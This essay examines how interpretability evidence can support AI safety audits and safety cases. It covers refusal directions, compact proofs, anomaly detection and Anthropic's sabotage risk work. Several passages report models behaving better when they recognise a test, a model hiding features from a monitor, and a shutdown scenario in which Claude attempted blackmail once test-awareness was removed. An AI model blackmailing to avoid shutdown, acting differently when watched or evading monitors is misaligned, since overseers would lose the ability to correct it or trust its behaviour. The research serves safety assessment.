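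Counting refusal phrases can also mislead in steering experiments. When He and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B with their refusal feature, the share of unsafe prompts in one test set that drew a stock refusal phrase rose from 69% to 95%. On safe prompts it rose from 3% to 52%, so the feature made the model refuse more in general. Steering with a random feature lowered the share on unsafe prompts to 2%. They attribute this drop to general disruption. A garbled reply contains no refusal phrase, so a phrase count would not distinguish it from a harmful answer.

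### Refusal directions in words

Many studies look for refusal in a direction of the residual stream instead of in neurons. They usually compute this direction by subtracting the average activation on requests the model should answer from the average on requests it should refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes such directions for separate categories of request and argues that refusal involves more than one direction.

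*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions that have no answer, such as a request for a fictional character's phone number. The researchers wrote 213 sets of matched questions, in which each question that calls for a refusal has a near-identical partner that the model can answer. They subtracted the model's activations on the answerable questions from its activations on the matching questions that call for refusal, which gave one direction for each kind of refusal. In six models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike.

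They then projected the final-layer directions of a Llama 3 model that they had trained further on refusals of both unanswerable and unsafe questions. The part that the two directions share raised "sorry", "regret" and "currently" and lowered "yes", "sure" and "certainly". The difference between the directions separated "Based" and "presently", which went with unanswerable questions, from "legal", "illegal" and "privacy", which went with unsafe ones.

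These lists are easy to read partly because Son and colleagues kept only tokens that begin a word, use plain ASCII characters and are 3 to 18 characters long. They state that they did this only to make the vocabulary interpretable for English prompts. But the filter removes word endings, punctuation and other scripts, the tokens that usually make a list look meaningless, so even a random vector would produce a tidy list. If three in ten of 128,000 tokens pass the filter, the best score for a random vector falls only from about 4.4 to about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the top words score nearly as high as the fragments they replaced. People also find themes more readily in whole words, as the annotators in Geva and colleagues' study did even with random vectors.

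The filter cannot explain the whole list, because it ignores meaning and so would not group "sorry" with "regret". Those words appear because Son and colleagues took final-layer activations at the last token of the prompt, where a projection shows how the scores for the next word change. The model is about to refuse at that point, so the scores for refusal words rise. The list is probably accurate, but it mostly shows what the model is about to write.

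Their steering experiment also does not show that the readable directions cause refusals, because they steered with different vectors. The steering directions came from a quarter to halfway through the network, while the directions they turned into words came from the final layer. Steering increased refusals strongly in the Llama model, moderately in Qwen and only weakly in Gemma.

The same filter could also hide a correct reading. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines the direction in Qwen3-1.7B that separates "don't know" replies from wrong answers. In a late layer, its ten highest-scoring tokens are all versions of "as", followed by "there". Many of the model's refusals begin with these words, so the paper interprets the direction as a commitment to an opening word, not as a representation of what the model knows. Without knowing how the refusals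 begin, we could mistake these tokens for noise. Son and colleagues' filter would have deleted all ten versions of "as" because the word has only two letters. It would also have removed some of the evidence in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), where a vector that makes a model behave more safely projects to words for caution in English and several other languages.

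Researchers could easily check how much a filter contributes by printing each word's rank in the full vocabulary and putting random vectors through the same filter. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) used a related control in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. They measured how strongly each part of a model promotes refusal words on harmful prompts, then divided this by the median for 16 matched sets of other words. Across 18 pairs of models, the ratio for the layers of neurons was 1.10 in the base models and 4.20 in the chat models, so the chat models' preference for refusal words is not just a general tendency to promote words more strongly.

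### Two opposite errors

An auditor who relies on vocabulary projection can mistake a readable component for the safety mechanism. The fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B are easy to misread this way, because they promote openings that refuse over openings that comply, and ablating them removes the usual refusal. But the model still warned about the harm in most of the replies that changed. An auditor who checked only these neurons could miss damage to whatever produces the warnings, or could report a loss of safety when only the style of the replies had changed.

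The layer at which refusal words appear is no better a guide to where the model decides to refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applied the logit lens to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. At the position where the model was about to write "sorry", the word was not the top token in any of the refusals at layer 18, but it was the top token in all 17 by layer 23. The paper warns that this does not locate the decision to refuse.

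The auditor can also pass over a component because its projection is unreadable. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) describes two vectors that steer models towards or away from refusing, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 3B. Neither gives an interpretable list under the logit lens. But when the vector s is part of the stream, each attention head transforms it before writing it back, and the result can be projected too:

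ordinary projection = W_U s
projection through a head = W_U W_O W_V s

Here W_V is the matrix that computes the head's values, and W_O is the matrix that turns them into its output. After this step, both vectors projected to words about harm and refusal for some heads. The vectors had content that attention heads could extract but that didn't show up when the unembedding was applied directly.

When the study held every head's attention pattern fixed, the effect of steering fell by only about 9%. The vectors therefore work mainly by changing what the heads copy rather than where they attend, and the new projections follow this copying route. However, a model has hundreds of heads, and a search through hundreds of lists will turn up some themes by chance. Some heads gave the same words for vectors that the researchers had made in different ways, which makes chance a less likely explanation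 for those words. Other heads did not, including one that gave words about harm for two of the vectors but not for a third.

An auditor could also easily overlook the role of early attention layers in refusal. Weng and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using what each layer adds to the residual stream. The signal was clearest in attention, especially in the early layers, and was already present in the base models. Further training did not consistently make it clearer, but neurons promoted refusal words more strongly after training in all 18 pairs of base and further-trained models. The median share of this promotion that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%.

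In six reasoning models, the probes could still detect harmfulness during the reasoning, but the neurons hardly promoted refusal words until the answer began. An auditor who projected the neurons' output during the reasoning would therefore see little sign of a coming refusal, although the model already represented the harm.

To test whether the two stages are connected, Weng and colleagues altered the early attention outputs, which shifted the final preference for refusal words. Restoring the later neuron layers to their original outputs removed much of that shift, while restoring the later attention layers removed much less. The readable neurons therefore pass on a signal from the early attention layers.

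## What kinds of explanation an auditor could demand

An auditor who learns that a vector steers refusal but projects to word fragments still has to decide what kind of explanation to ask the developer for. If the auditor only asks for the vector to be explained, the developer could respond with anything from a count of refusals to a proof of a theorem about the weights, and these explanations support different conclusions.

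| Account | Claim it supports | Test it must pass | Safety question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evidence alone | The model behaves this way, at this rate, on inputs like these | The rate holds on new inputs that the developer did not choose | How often does the model refuse requests of this type? |
| Localisation | Changing this component changes the behaviour | The effect exceeds that of matched control components and holds on new inputs | Which parts should the developer recheck after further training? |
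| Label | The component represents X | X predicts the component's activation on new text, and changing the component changes how the model handles X | Did the model register that a request was harmful? |
| Functional role | The component does a stated job for other components | The role predicts the results of interventions that nobody has run yet | In what circumstances should the behaviour fail? |
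| Formal account | A precisely defined property holds, or has an estimated probability, given the weights | A computer can check the derivation or score the estimate | How likely is a failure that is too rare to appear in tests? |

None of these accounts requires a readable vocabulary projection.

### Behavioural evidence alone

The argument for examining only a model's behaviour is that behaviour is what the auditor ultimately cares about. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a pragmatic school of interpretability with this outlook. Its members choose tasks that stand in for the real goal and judge a method by its results on them, whether or not it describes the model's internals well. An auditor who took this view could accept an unreadable component as long as the model passed well-chosen tests.

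An auditor can also use behavioural tests to bound a model's failure rate. If the model refuses all of n independent harmful requests, the auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate on requests drawn in the same way is below about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 0.05. For 3,000 requests, that bound is about one in a thousand. It doesn't apply to other kinds of request, or to a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

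*Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that behavioural tests, however well run, cannot establish that a model has no hidden objectives or that its most dangerous capabilities stay within a limit. The paper applies this argument only to the highest-stakes claims and adds that interpretability is not yet mature enough to verify those claims on its own.

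In reply to the pragmatic school, Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out other mechanisms that would pass the task but fail at the real goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that stopped working when the data changed.

### Localisation

In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue for using localisation as audit evidence. Activation patching tests a specific, falsifiable hypothesis, and another team can repeat the experiment. The paper suggests that certifiers could run a standard set of interventions on each new version of a model to check that its circuits still behave the same way. It contrasts such evidence with "explanation theater", compelling stories that fail under scrutiny and could give auditors false confidence.

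The effect of removing part of a model depends on how much the researcher removes. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, studied a small language model in which many units each compute whether two conditions both hold. Removing any one of these units typically had almost no effect on the model's predictions, but removing all of them raised the loss by 0.65, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by almost half.

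### Labels: detecting and naming

Oskin designed this model to be easier to read than an ordinary one, which makes it possible to measure separately how cleanly a unit detects something and whether its output has a name. Each unit in its neuron layers combines two operands, A and B, which a sigmoid function keeps between 0 and 1:

A = σ(w_A · x), B = σ(w_B · x)
unit = A × B ("A and B") or A × (1 − B) ("A and not B")

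Training penalises values near midway between 0 and 1, so each operand comes to act like a yes-or-no answer. Oskin counts an operand as a clean detector if more than half of its values are within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and it varies enough across inputs to show that it isn't stuck at one answer. By this measure, 78% of the operands were clean. But training did not constrain what the units wrote to the residual stream, and only 38.7% of them gave a recognisable category of words under the logit lens. Counting units that were readable under either the logit lens or a learned lens raised the share to 65.3%, which left about 35% unreadable under both.

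Even when a detector is clean, someone still has to find out what it detects. Oskin did this for one signal whose output favoured no token. The signal was spread over 21 units and appeared at clause and sentence boundaries, at words such as "But", "If" and "When". "Clause boundary" is therefore a reasonable label, based on the text that activates the units.

The exact percentages are less certain than the difference between detecting and naming. Oskin trained only one model of each design, with 125 million parameters. Many operands also barely met the requirement for variation, so the share of clean detectors can shift by tens of percentage points during training.

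In an audit, a component's label is most useful for distinguishing two failures that produce the same behavior but need different fixes. If a model complies with a harmful request, a well-tested "harmful request" component can help show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and complied anyway.

But a readable output does not make a component a better place for the repair. Oskin edited units to promote chosen words and measured how much the edits changed predictions where the units were inactive. These side effects tended to be smaller for units that gave more decisive answers (rank correlation −0.56) and larger for units with nameable outputs (0.48).

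### Functional roles

A component's role is what it responds to, what it passes on and which later parts use it. For example, entropy neurons lower the model's confidence by changing the final normalisation. Knowing a component's role helps an auditor decide where to look for failures. Suppose a developer says that a component checks the user's latest message for harmful requests and passes the result to the heads that start a refusal. A harmful request split across two messages should then be more likely to get through, and the auditor can test this.

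Several accounts of a component's role may fit the same results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists as open questions how much confidence an explanation deserves when others fit equally well, and whether to expect a single correct one. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot separate an equivalence class. An auditor does not need to choose between two accounts that predict the same failures in every situation the audit covers, because the choice would not change the decision. If the predictions differ, the developer has to find an experiment that separates the accounts.

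### Compact proofs

A formal account describes what a component does in mathematics that a computer can check. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head and no neurons. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller, and copies whatever it attends to.

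To prove how accurate a model is, we could run it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. Understanding the model allows a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues proved that if one of these models is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the full sequence. Even shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number, and use the worst case for everything this explanation leaves out.

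| Proof | Computer operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher in models whose attention fitted the explanation more closely. A proof can therefore be used to grade an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a general form of this method, in which a program takes the model's weights and an explanation from any source and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. A better explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter computation, even if no person finds it enlightening.

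The drawback is that worst-case errors multiply. Gross and colleagues tried replacing three of the head's matrices with simple approximations, each with a small error. The proof had to allow for the worst way these errors could combine, so its error term was orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee became useless. Their models also had only one layer, and people had to write the proofs by hand.

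*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave useful bounds for single layers of neurons but not for the whole model. A proof also needs a formal definition of success, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for identifying a harmful request.

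### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that supported the work on compact proofs, does not expect provable guarantees to work for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between parts of the network, including coincidences nobody has reason to expect, and that it is very hard to prove that something lacks structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. But if we treat the digits as random, because nobody has found a pattern in them, we get a sensible estimate of one in ten.

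A heuristic explanation applies this reasoning to a network. It treats the parts as independent by default, accounts for any structure that someone has pointed out, and produces a best guess that later discoveries can overturn. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Research update* compares the estimating program to a proof checker, because it takes a formal expression and arguments about it as input. People need not be able to read those arguments. ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation for the model that finds the largest number. The explanation's accuracy estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees from the proofs, because it approximated the errors instead of assuming the worst case.

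ARC scores these explanations by counting bits of surprise:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The worked example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 possible settings. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which gives a total of 256 bits. Someone then notices that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Specifying this takes 1 bit and leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) bits of surprise, for a total of about 107. Someone who looks more closely finds that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. Specifying this takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise, because "P or not P" is always true, so the total is 23.

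The score also helps an auditor decide when to stop looking for a better explanation. If a model has simply memorised some facts, a lookup table is a good enough explanation unless another explanation has a lower total score.

### Asking whether the usual reason still applies

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes how such an explanation could help with safety. Its example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. If a thief swapped it for a perfect fake between two frames, the model would still predict a picture of a diamond. But the usual explanation, that the diamond stayed in place and reflected light, would no longer account for that prediction.

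Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag this case. Let f be some measure of the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. For a new input x, the detector considers the deviation

f(x) − average of f over the training data

and estimates how much of it comes from the mechanisms that normally make f vary. If most of it comes from somewhere else, the detector raises an alarm. ARC hopes that this would catch a model that answers honestly during training only because it expects dishonesty to be punished, and starts to deceive people after release. Nobody would have to name the component responsible. This makes the approach attractive for components that people can't read.

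As a first test, ARC proposes planting a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) and checking whether a detector recognises the inputs that activate it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports an early finding that features interact significantly in models with planted backdoors, which may help with detection.

The clearest results so far concern much simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method describes the activations at each layer by their means, covariances and higher-order statistics called cumulants, and calculates how each layer changes these. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat random sampling across amounts of compute spanning seven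 orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rarer events, where behavioural tests are weakest. However, the networks were untrained, with random weights, the inputs were random noise, and the method copes less well with depth than sampling does.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the conjecture these experiments test now guides much of its work. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the conjecture is that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. This could supply a formal standard for understanding a network, where an explanation counts if it lets us predict the network's behaviour at least as efficiently as we could by running it.

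In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026, says that its plan rests on two bets. The first, which he considers very likely, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already named this step as the main technical risk. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's researchers unnecessary. He also notes that nobody can yet analyse how GPT-5.6 works well enough to predict how often it solves simple maths problems. An auditor can't reasonably demand such an explanation of a large language model today.

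### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Until formal accounts are practical, the auditor has to check by hand whether a developer's wording matches the experiments. Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the causal question that they answer, and use refusal as their example:

- *Association.* If activations at a layer predict refusal, refusal is decodable there. This doesn't show that the layer computes it.
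- *Intervention.* If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the change has that effect under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new attacks.
- *Counterfactual.* For one prompt on which the model complied, a particular change would have made it refuse. This doesn't automatically carry over to other prompts.

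In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half could be read as stronger than the experiments supported. The annotators judged a claim's strength partly by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the result does not mean that half the findings were wrong. Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem to unsettled terminology.

They list seven ways in which a claim can outrun its evidence. Four are familiar from the experiments with probes and patching: mistaking a correlation for a cause, decodable information for information that the model uses, an effect on the tested prompts for a general one, and a sufficient component for a necessary one. The other three treat one possible answer as the only one:

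- A circuit that can produce a behaviour becomes "the" circuit, although others may produce it too.
- The direction that a probe found becomes the only place where a concept is stored, although the concept may occupy several dimensions.
- A set of features that reconstructs the activations well becomes the true set, although other sets might do equally well.

Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual question and warn that such questions are very hard to settle. They are easier in one respect for a neural network than for a patient, because a researcher can rerun exactly the same prompt with one component changed. But it is hard to decide what else to hold fixed. A component may seem essential when the researcher freezes the backup heads but unnecessary when those heads are free to respond. A developer who claims that a component is necessary should therefore state which of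 these experiments supports the claim.

### Eight requirements and two gaps

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sets eight requirements for audits of this kind. Under these requirements, domain experts, such as doctors or lawyers, first define the safety property. Technical auditors then locate the relevant circuits and validate them. Their explanation must be in the experts' terms and include an estimate of how much of the mechanism it covers. Finally, someone must verify that any correction lasts and has no harmful side effects.

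The paper finds that current methods fail two of the eight. No method can automatically locate circuits in large models, and none can faithfully translate a circuit into an expert's concepts with measured coverage.

The second gap matters most for components with meaningless projections, because their top tokens don't suggest an explanation and a person has to propose one. Without a figure for coverage, a hospital might hear that a component "checks for drug interactions" and never learn that this describes only half of what it does. Coverage also affects whether anyone can verify that a particular harmful mechanism is absent, a question raised in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). If an explanation leaves out half of a circuit's effect, the harmful mechanism could be in that half.

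### A hypothetical audit file

Suppose a company sells a coding agent that should ask the user before it runs an irreversible command. The developer finds an attention head, H, that affects this behaviour. H's top tokens are "ovich", "rpt" and "ulle". (The head and all the numbers that follow are invented.)

The file first describes the agent's behaviour. On 800 tasks, half of which involve an irreversible command, the agent asks before acting in 92% of the irreversible cases and 4% of the others, so it makes the right choice 94% of the time. The developer counts a reply as asking only if the agent stops and waits for an answer, because it could write "Are you sure?" and run the command anyway. When the developer replaces H's output with its average over all 800 tasks, the agent asks in 41% of the irreversible cases and 5% of the others, and makes the right choice 68% of the time.

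As controls, the developer does the same to each of 20 heads that are in nearby layers and have outputs of similar size. This never lowers the score by more than 2 points, compared with 26 for H.

The developer then claims that H detects that a command is irreversible and passes this on to a later head, which makes the agent ask. Alternatively, H may respond only to the word "delete", which appears in most of the irreversible tasks. To distinguish between these explanations, the auditor writes new tasks of four kinds, and the developer records predictions before seeing any results. They copy H's output from each kind of task into a harmless one, in which the agent only lists some files and almost never asks.

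| Where H's output comes from | Prediction if H detects irreversibility | Prediction if H detects "delete" | Rise in how often the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes files, no backup | Large | Large | 48 points |
| Deletes files, backup exists | Small | Large | 15 points |
| Overwrites files, no backup | Large | Small | 39 points |
| Overwrites files, backup exists | Small | Small | 3 points |

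Removing the backup raises the effect by 33 points when the command deletes files and by 36 when it overwrites them. Using "delete" instead of "overwrite" raises it by only 9 to 12 points. The developer's account is mostly right, but H also responds a little to the word. The developer may amend the role to include this, but then has to test it on fresh tasks, because the amendment is based on these results. The claim about the later head needs its own experiment, such as blocking H's effect on that head alone and checking whether the agent stops asking.

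To measure how much the role explains, the developer replaces H's output with one of two fixed vectors. One is H's average output on irreversible commands and the other its average on reversible ones, and people who have not seen the activations decide which applies to each task. The agent now makes the right choice 85% of the time, so

share explained = (85 − 68) / (94 − 68) = 65%

The developer should calculate this share from the agent's behaviour, not from the variance of H's output. In the deep layers of Oskin's model, a single pattern made up most of the variance in what a group of units wrote. But at one of those layers, restoring that pattern alone recovered only 3.7% of the performance lost by removing the group.

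The last item covers side effects. Suppose the developer wants to double H's output to make the agent more careful. Doubling it raises the share of irreversible commands for which the agent asks for approval to 97%, but it also raises the share for other commands from 4% to 21%. Users might then start approving everything without reading it.

| If the file lacks | The auditor cannot conclude that |
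|---|---|
| A precise measure of the behaviour | H affects whether the agent waits for permission, and not just how it words its replies |
| Controls | H matters more than similar heads do |
| A stated role with predictions fixed in advance | The role is more than a story fitted to known results |
| The share of the effect explained | The role accounts for most of H's importance |
| Tests of rival accounts | H detects irreversibility, and not something that usually accompanies it |
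| Side effects | Strengthening H is a safe repair |

The fragments in H's token list don't prevent the developer from supplying any of these items. But even a complete file on H would cover only part of the mechanism behind the agent's caution. The agent still asks before 41% of irreversible commands when H is ablated, so some other part of the model must also lead it to ask, and the developer would need a second file for that part.

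## Does an unreadable mechanism undermine assurance?

A file like the one on head H supports a few conclusions about one component, but whoever decides whether the company may sell its coding agent needs a conclusion about the whole agent. Safety engineers usually reach such conclusions with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

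### How an assurance case works

An assurance case starts with a claim, for example that the agent will delete a customer's data without permission in fewer than one session in 10,000. The argument divides this claim into smaller ones, each of which needs evidence. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. Some defeaters count against the claim itself, such as a customer's report of a deleted database. Others are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the agent deleted nothing in testing, but every test used a folder of ten files, the tests are weak evidence of how it would behave on a company's servers.

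Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a template for the interpretability part of an assurance case. The developer has to show that an explanation is faithful to the system and reaches the right people at the right time in a form they can use. Ward and Habli warn that even an explanation that closely matches a system can mislead, partly because quite different explanations may match it equally well.

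Ward and Habli's worked example is a DeepMind system for diagnosing retinal disease. One neural network turns an eye scan into a map of the tissues, and a second turns the map into a diagnosis. Doctors can inspect the map, which resembles a step in their own practice. Ward and Habli accept this as a suitable kind of interpretability for doctors, although nobody has interpreted either network. So even an assurance case that requires interpretability may not require anyone to explain a neuron.

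For advanced AI systems, the main claim is often that the system will not cause a catastrophe. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments for this claim into four types:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- The controls around it are strong enough to prevent one.
- It is trustworthy even though it could cause harm.
- Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

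Interpretability matters most for the third type, because a trustworthy model and one that would misbehave given the opportunity may behave identically in tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguishes two uses. A developer can use interpretability only to detect misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour the developer did not intend, and use other evidence to show that the detector is accurate. Or the developer can use interpretability to remove the misalignment.

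### The argument from illegibility

Components that nobody can read seem to threaten any case that uses interpretability in these ways. The argument runs as follows:

1. The case relies on interpretability to rule out harmful behaviour that tests did not show.
2. Ruling it out requires knowing what every important component does.
3. Some important components have no function that anyone can state.

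Therefore the safety case fails. If so, the developer has not shown that the model is safe, but the model isn't necessarily dangerous. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a developer who wants to keep the case has to reject at least one of them.

### A sketch that relied on interpretability

The first premise is true of a safety case that Anthropic outlined in 2024. The company's scaling policy ties safeguards to a model's capability level, and Anthropic had suggested in it that a level called ASL-4 might require interpretability to show that catastrophic behaviour was unlikely. Roger Grosse then sketched three possible safety cases for that level on an Anthropic blog, one based on interpretability, one on control measures and one on the incentives that training creates. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a forum post that introduced them, quotes Grosse's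 warning that none of the three fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

The interpretability sketch depends on "features of high concern", such as one for the intention to carry out a harmful plan. The developer would find these features with a method like sparse autoencoders and monitor them while the model is in use. If they activated more than a handful of times, the developer would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one. The sketch's central claim is that the model could not sabotage the company or undermine oversight without setting off this monitoring.

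Goldowsky-Dill points out in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* that the withdrawal rule makes the features hard to find. An autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its data, but a feature of high concern must almost never occur in normal use. The developer would have to activate such a feature artificially, for instance by disturbing the model's activations or by feeding the model transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write, and then hope that real sabotage activates the same feature. In reply, a defender of the sketch accepted that this was an open problem and suggested that a combination might work better than a single feature, such as an active "harmful plan" feature with no sign that the model attributes the plan to a fictional character.

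Critics of the sketch also worried that the monitoring could miss some forms of sabotage. It would rely on experiments with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. If ablating a feature stops the misbehaviour, the feature was necessary for it in that model. But one commenter in *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* objects that another model might commit sabotage through a different combination of features, or through a mechanism that no feature describes.

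Another commenter notes that the sketch uses only three model organisms. Even if the monitoring worked on all three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 63%, because (1 − 0.63)³ is about 0.05. That bound also makes the generous assumption that the three are a random sample of the models that matter. A more hopeful commenter would be over 80% confident of catching any particular attempt if the same feature proved necessary in a diverse and realistic set of model organisms that researchers had hardly used to find it. But this commenter thinks researchers are unlikely to find such a feature.

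The sketch also assumes that a model can't hide a feature by controlling its own activations. One commenter suggested testing this by asking Claude to write a San Francisco travel guide while keeping its Golden Gate Bridge feature as inactive as possible. Gurnee and colleagues later ran a similar test with the Jacobian lens, telling Claude to copy a sentence without thinking about a named thing. They tried 40 things, including the bridge. In nearly every trial, the forbidden concept reached the lens's top five at some point in the sentence. This mildly supports the assumption, but suppression partly worked with other prompts, and the test doesn't show what a model could learn to do if training rewarded hiding.

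### A safety case without interpretability

A year after the sketches, Anthropic completed a real safety case that did not need the first premise. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, the report uses no interpretability or other white-box methods, which look inside the model.

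The first misalignment safety case took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) reports that the usual division into arguments about capability, alignment and control proved inadequate. The models could already do some "quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. The report instead weighed many imperfect pieces of evidence. According to the commentary, the report's openness about the strength of each piece is welcome, but such a loose process probably could not justify confidence if the model might be trying to manipulate the result.

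Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on interpretability, also argues for a more modest role. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he recommends the Jacobian lens more for finding hypotheses than for confirming them, and as a complement and backup to reading the model's written reasoning. He adds that basically no existing interpretability technique reliably flags everything important.

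This fits the change of direction that Nanda's team had announced in late 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. If interpretability is one layer of evidence among several, an unreadable component weakens that layer but does not invalidate the overall case.

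The main reply is that the other layers of assurance may be getting weaker. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Behavioural tests have a related weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. If a safety case depends on such tests, the developer may need evidence from inside the model, even if the original plan included none.

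### Good behaviour that depended on recognising a test

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment on this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's emails. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. The researchers ran six versions of this scenario 30 times each. The model never attempted blackmail in the 180 runs, but in 71% of them it stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test.

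While the model read the emails, before it wrote anything, the Jacobian lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers picked 28 tokens that clearly suggested a staged situation. They then reran the scenarios with those tokens' lens directions removed from the residual stream, in the band of layers where the lens works best.

| | Directions intact | Directions removed |
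|---|---|---|
| Model states that it is being tested | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

By the rule of 3/n, 180 clean runs would put the blackmail rate below 1.7% with 95% confidence. The second column shows why an auditor should not apply that bound to situations the model treats as real. The model still refused in the large majority of the altered runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

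Nanda cautions that the intervention may have worked by changing the written text rather than an unspoken belief. Removing the direction for "fake" makes the model less likely to write that word, and what a model writes early in its reasoning influences what it decides later. Nanda still expects some effect beyond the text, because the intact model did not attempt blackmail even when it never mentioned a test.

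In about 52 runs, the intact model mentioned no test and attempted no blackmail. The altered model attempted blackmail in at most 13 of the roughly 175 runs where it mentioned no test. If the intact model had attempted it at that rate, the chance of seeing no attempts would be roughly 2%. The true chance is probably higher because runs of the same scenario resemble one another, but the missing mentions of a test are still unlikely to explain the whole difference between the models. An auditor should also measure how often blackmail occurs after removing 28 unrelated directions, in case any damage of this size makes the model behave worse.

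### White-box evidence in audits before release

Anthropic has also used white-box evidence in its pre-release audits, which it reports in documents called system cards. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian for no apparent reason. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in short phrases, helped trace this to faulty training data. On ten of 16 evaluations, the same method found signs in more than 5% of cases that the model recognised it was being tested. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested.

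The 5% figure is barely above the 4% that the method gave on ordinary conversations, where there was no test to recognise. The readings also changed as expected when researchers steered the model's awareness or made the tests more realistic, which is more persuasive evidence.

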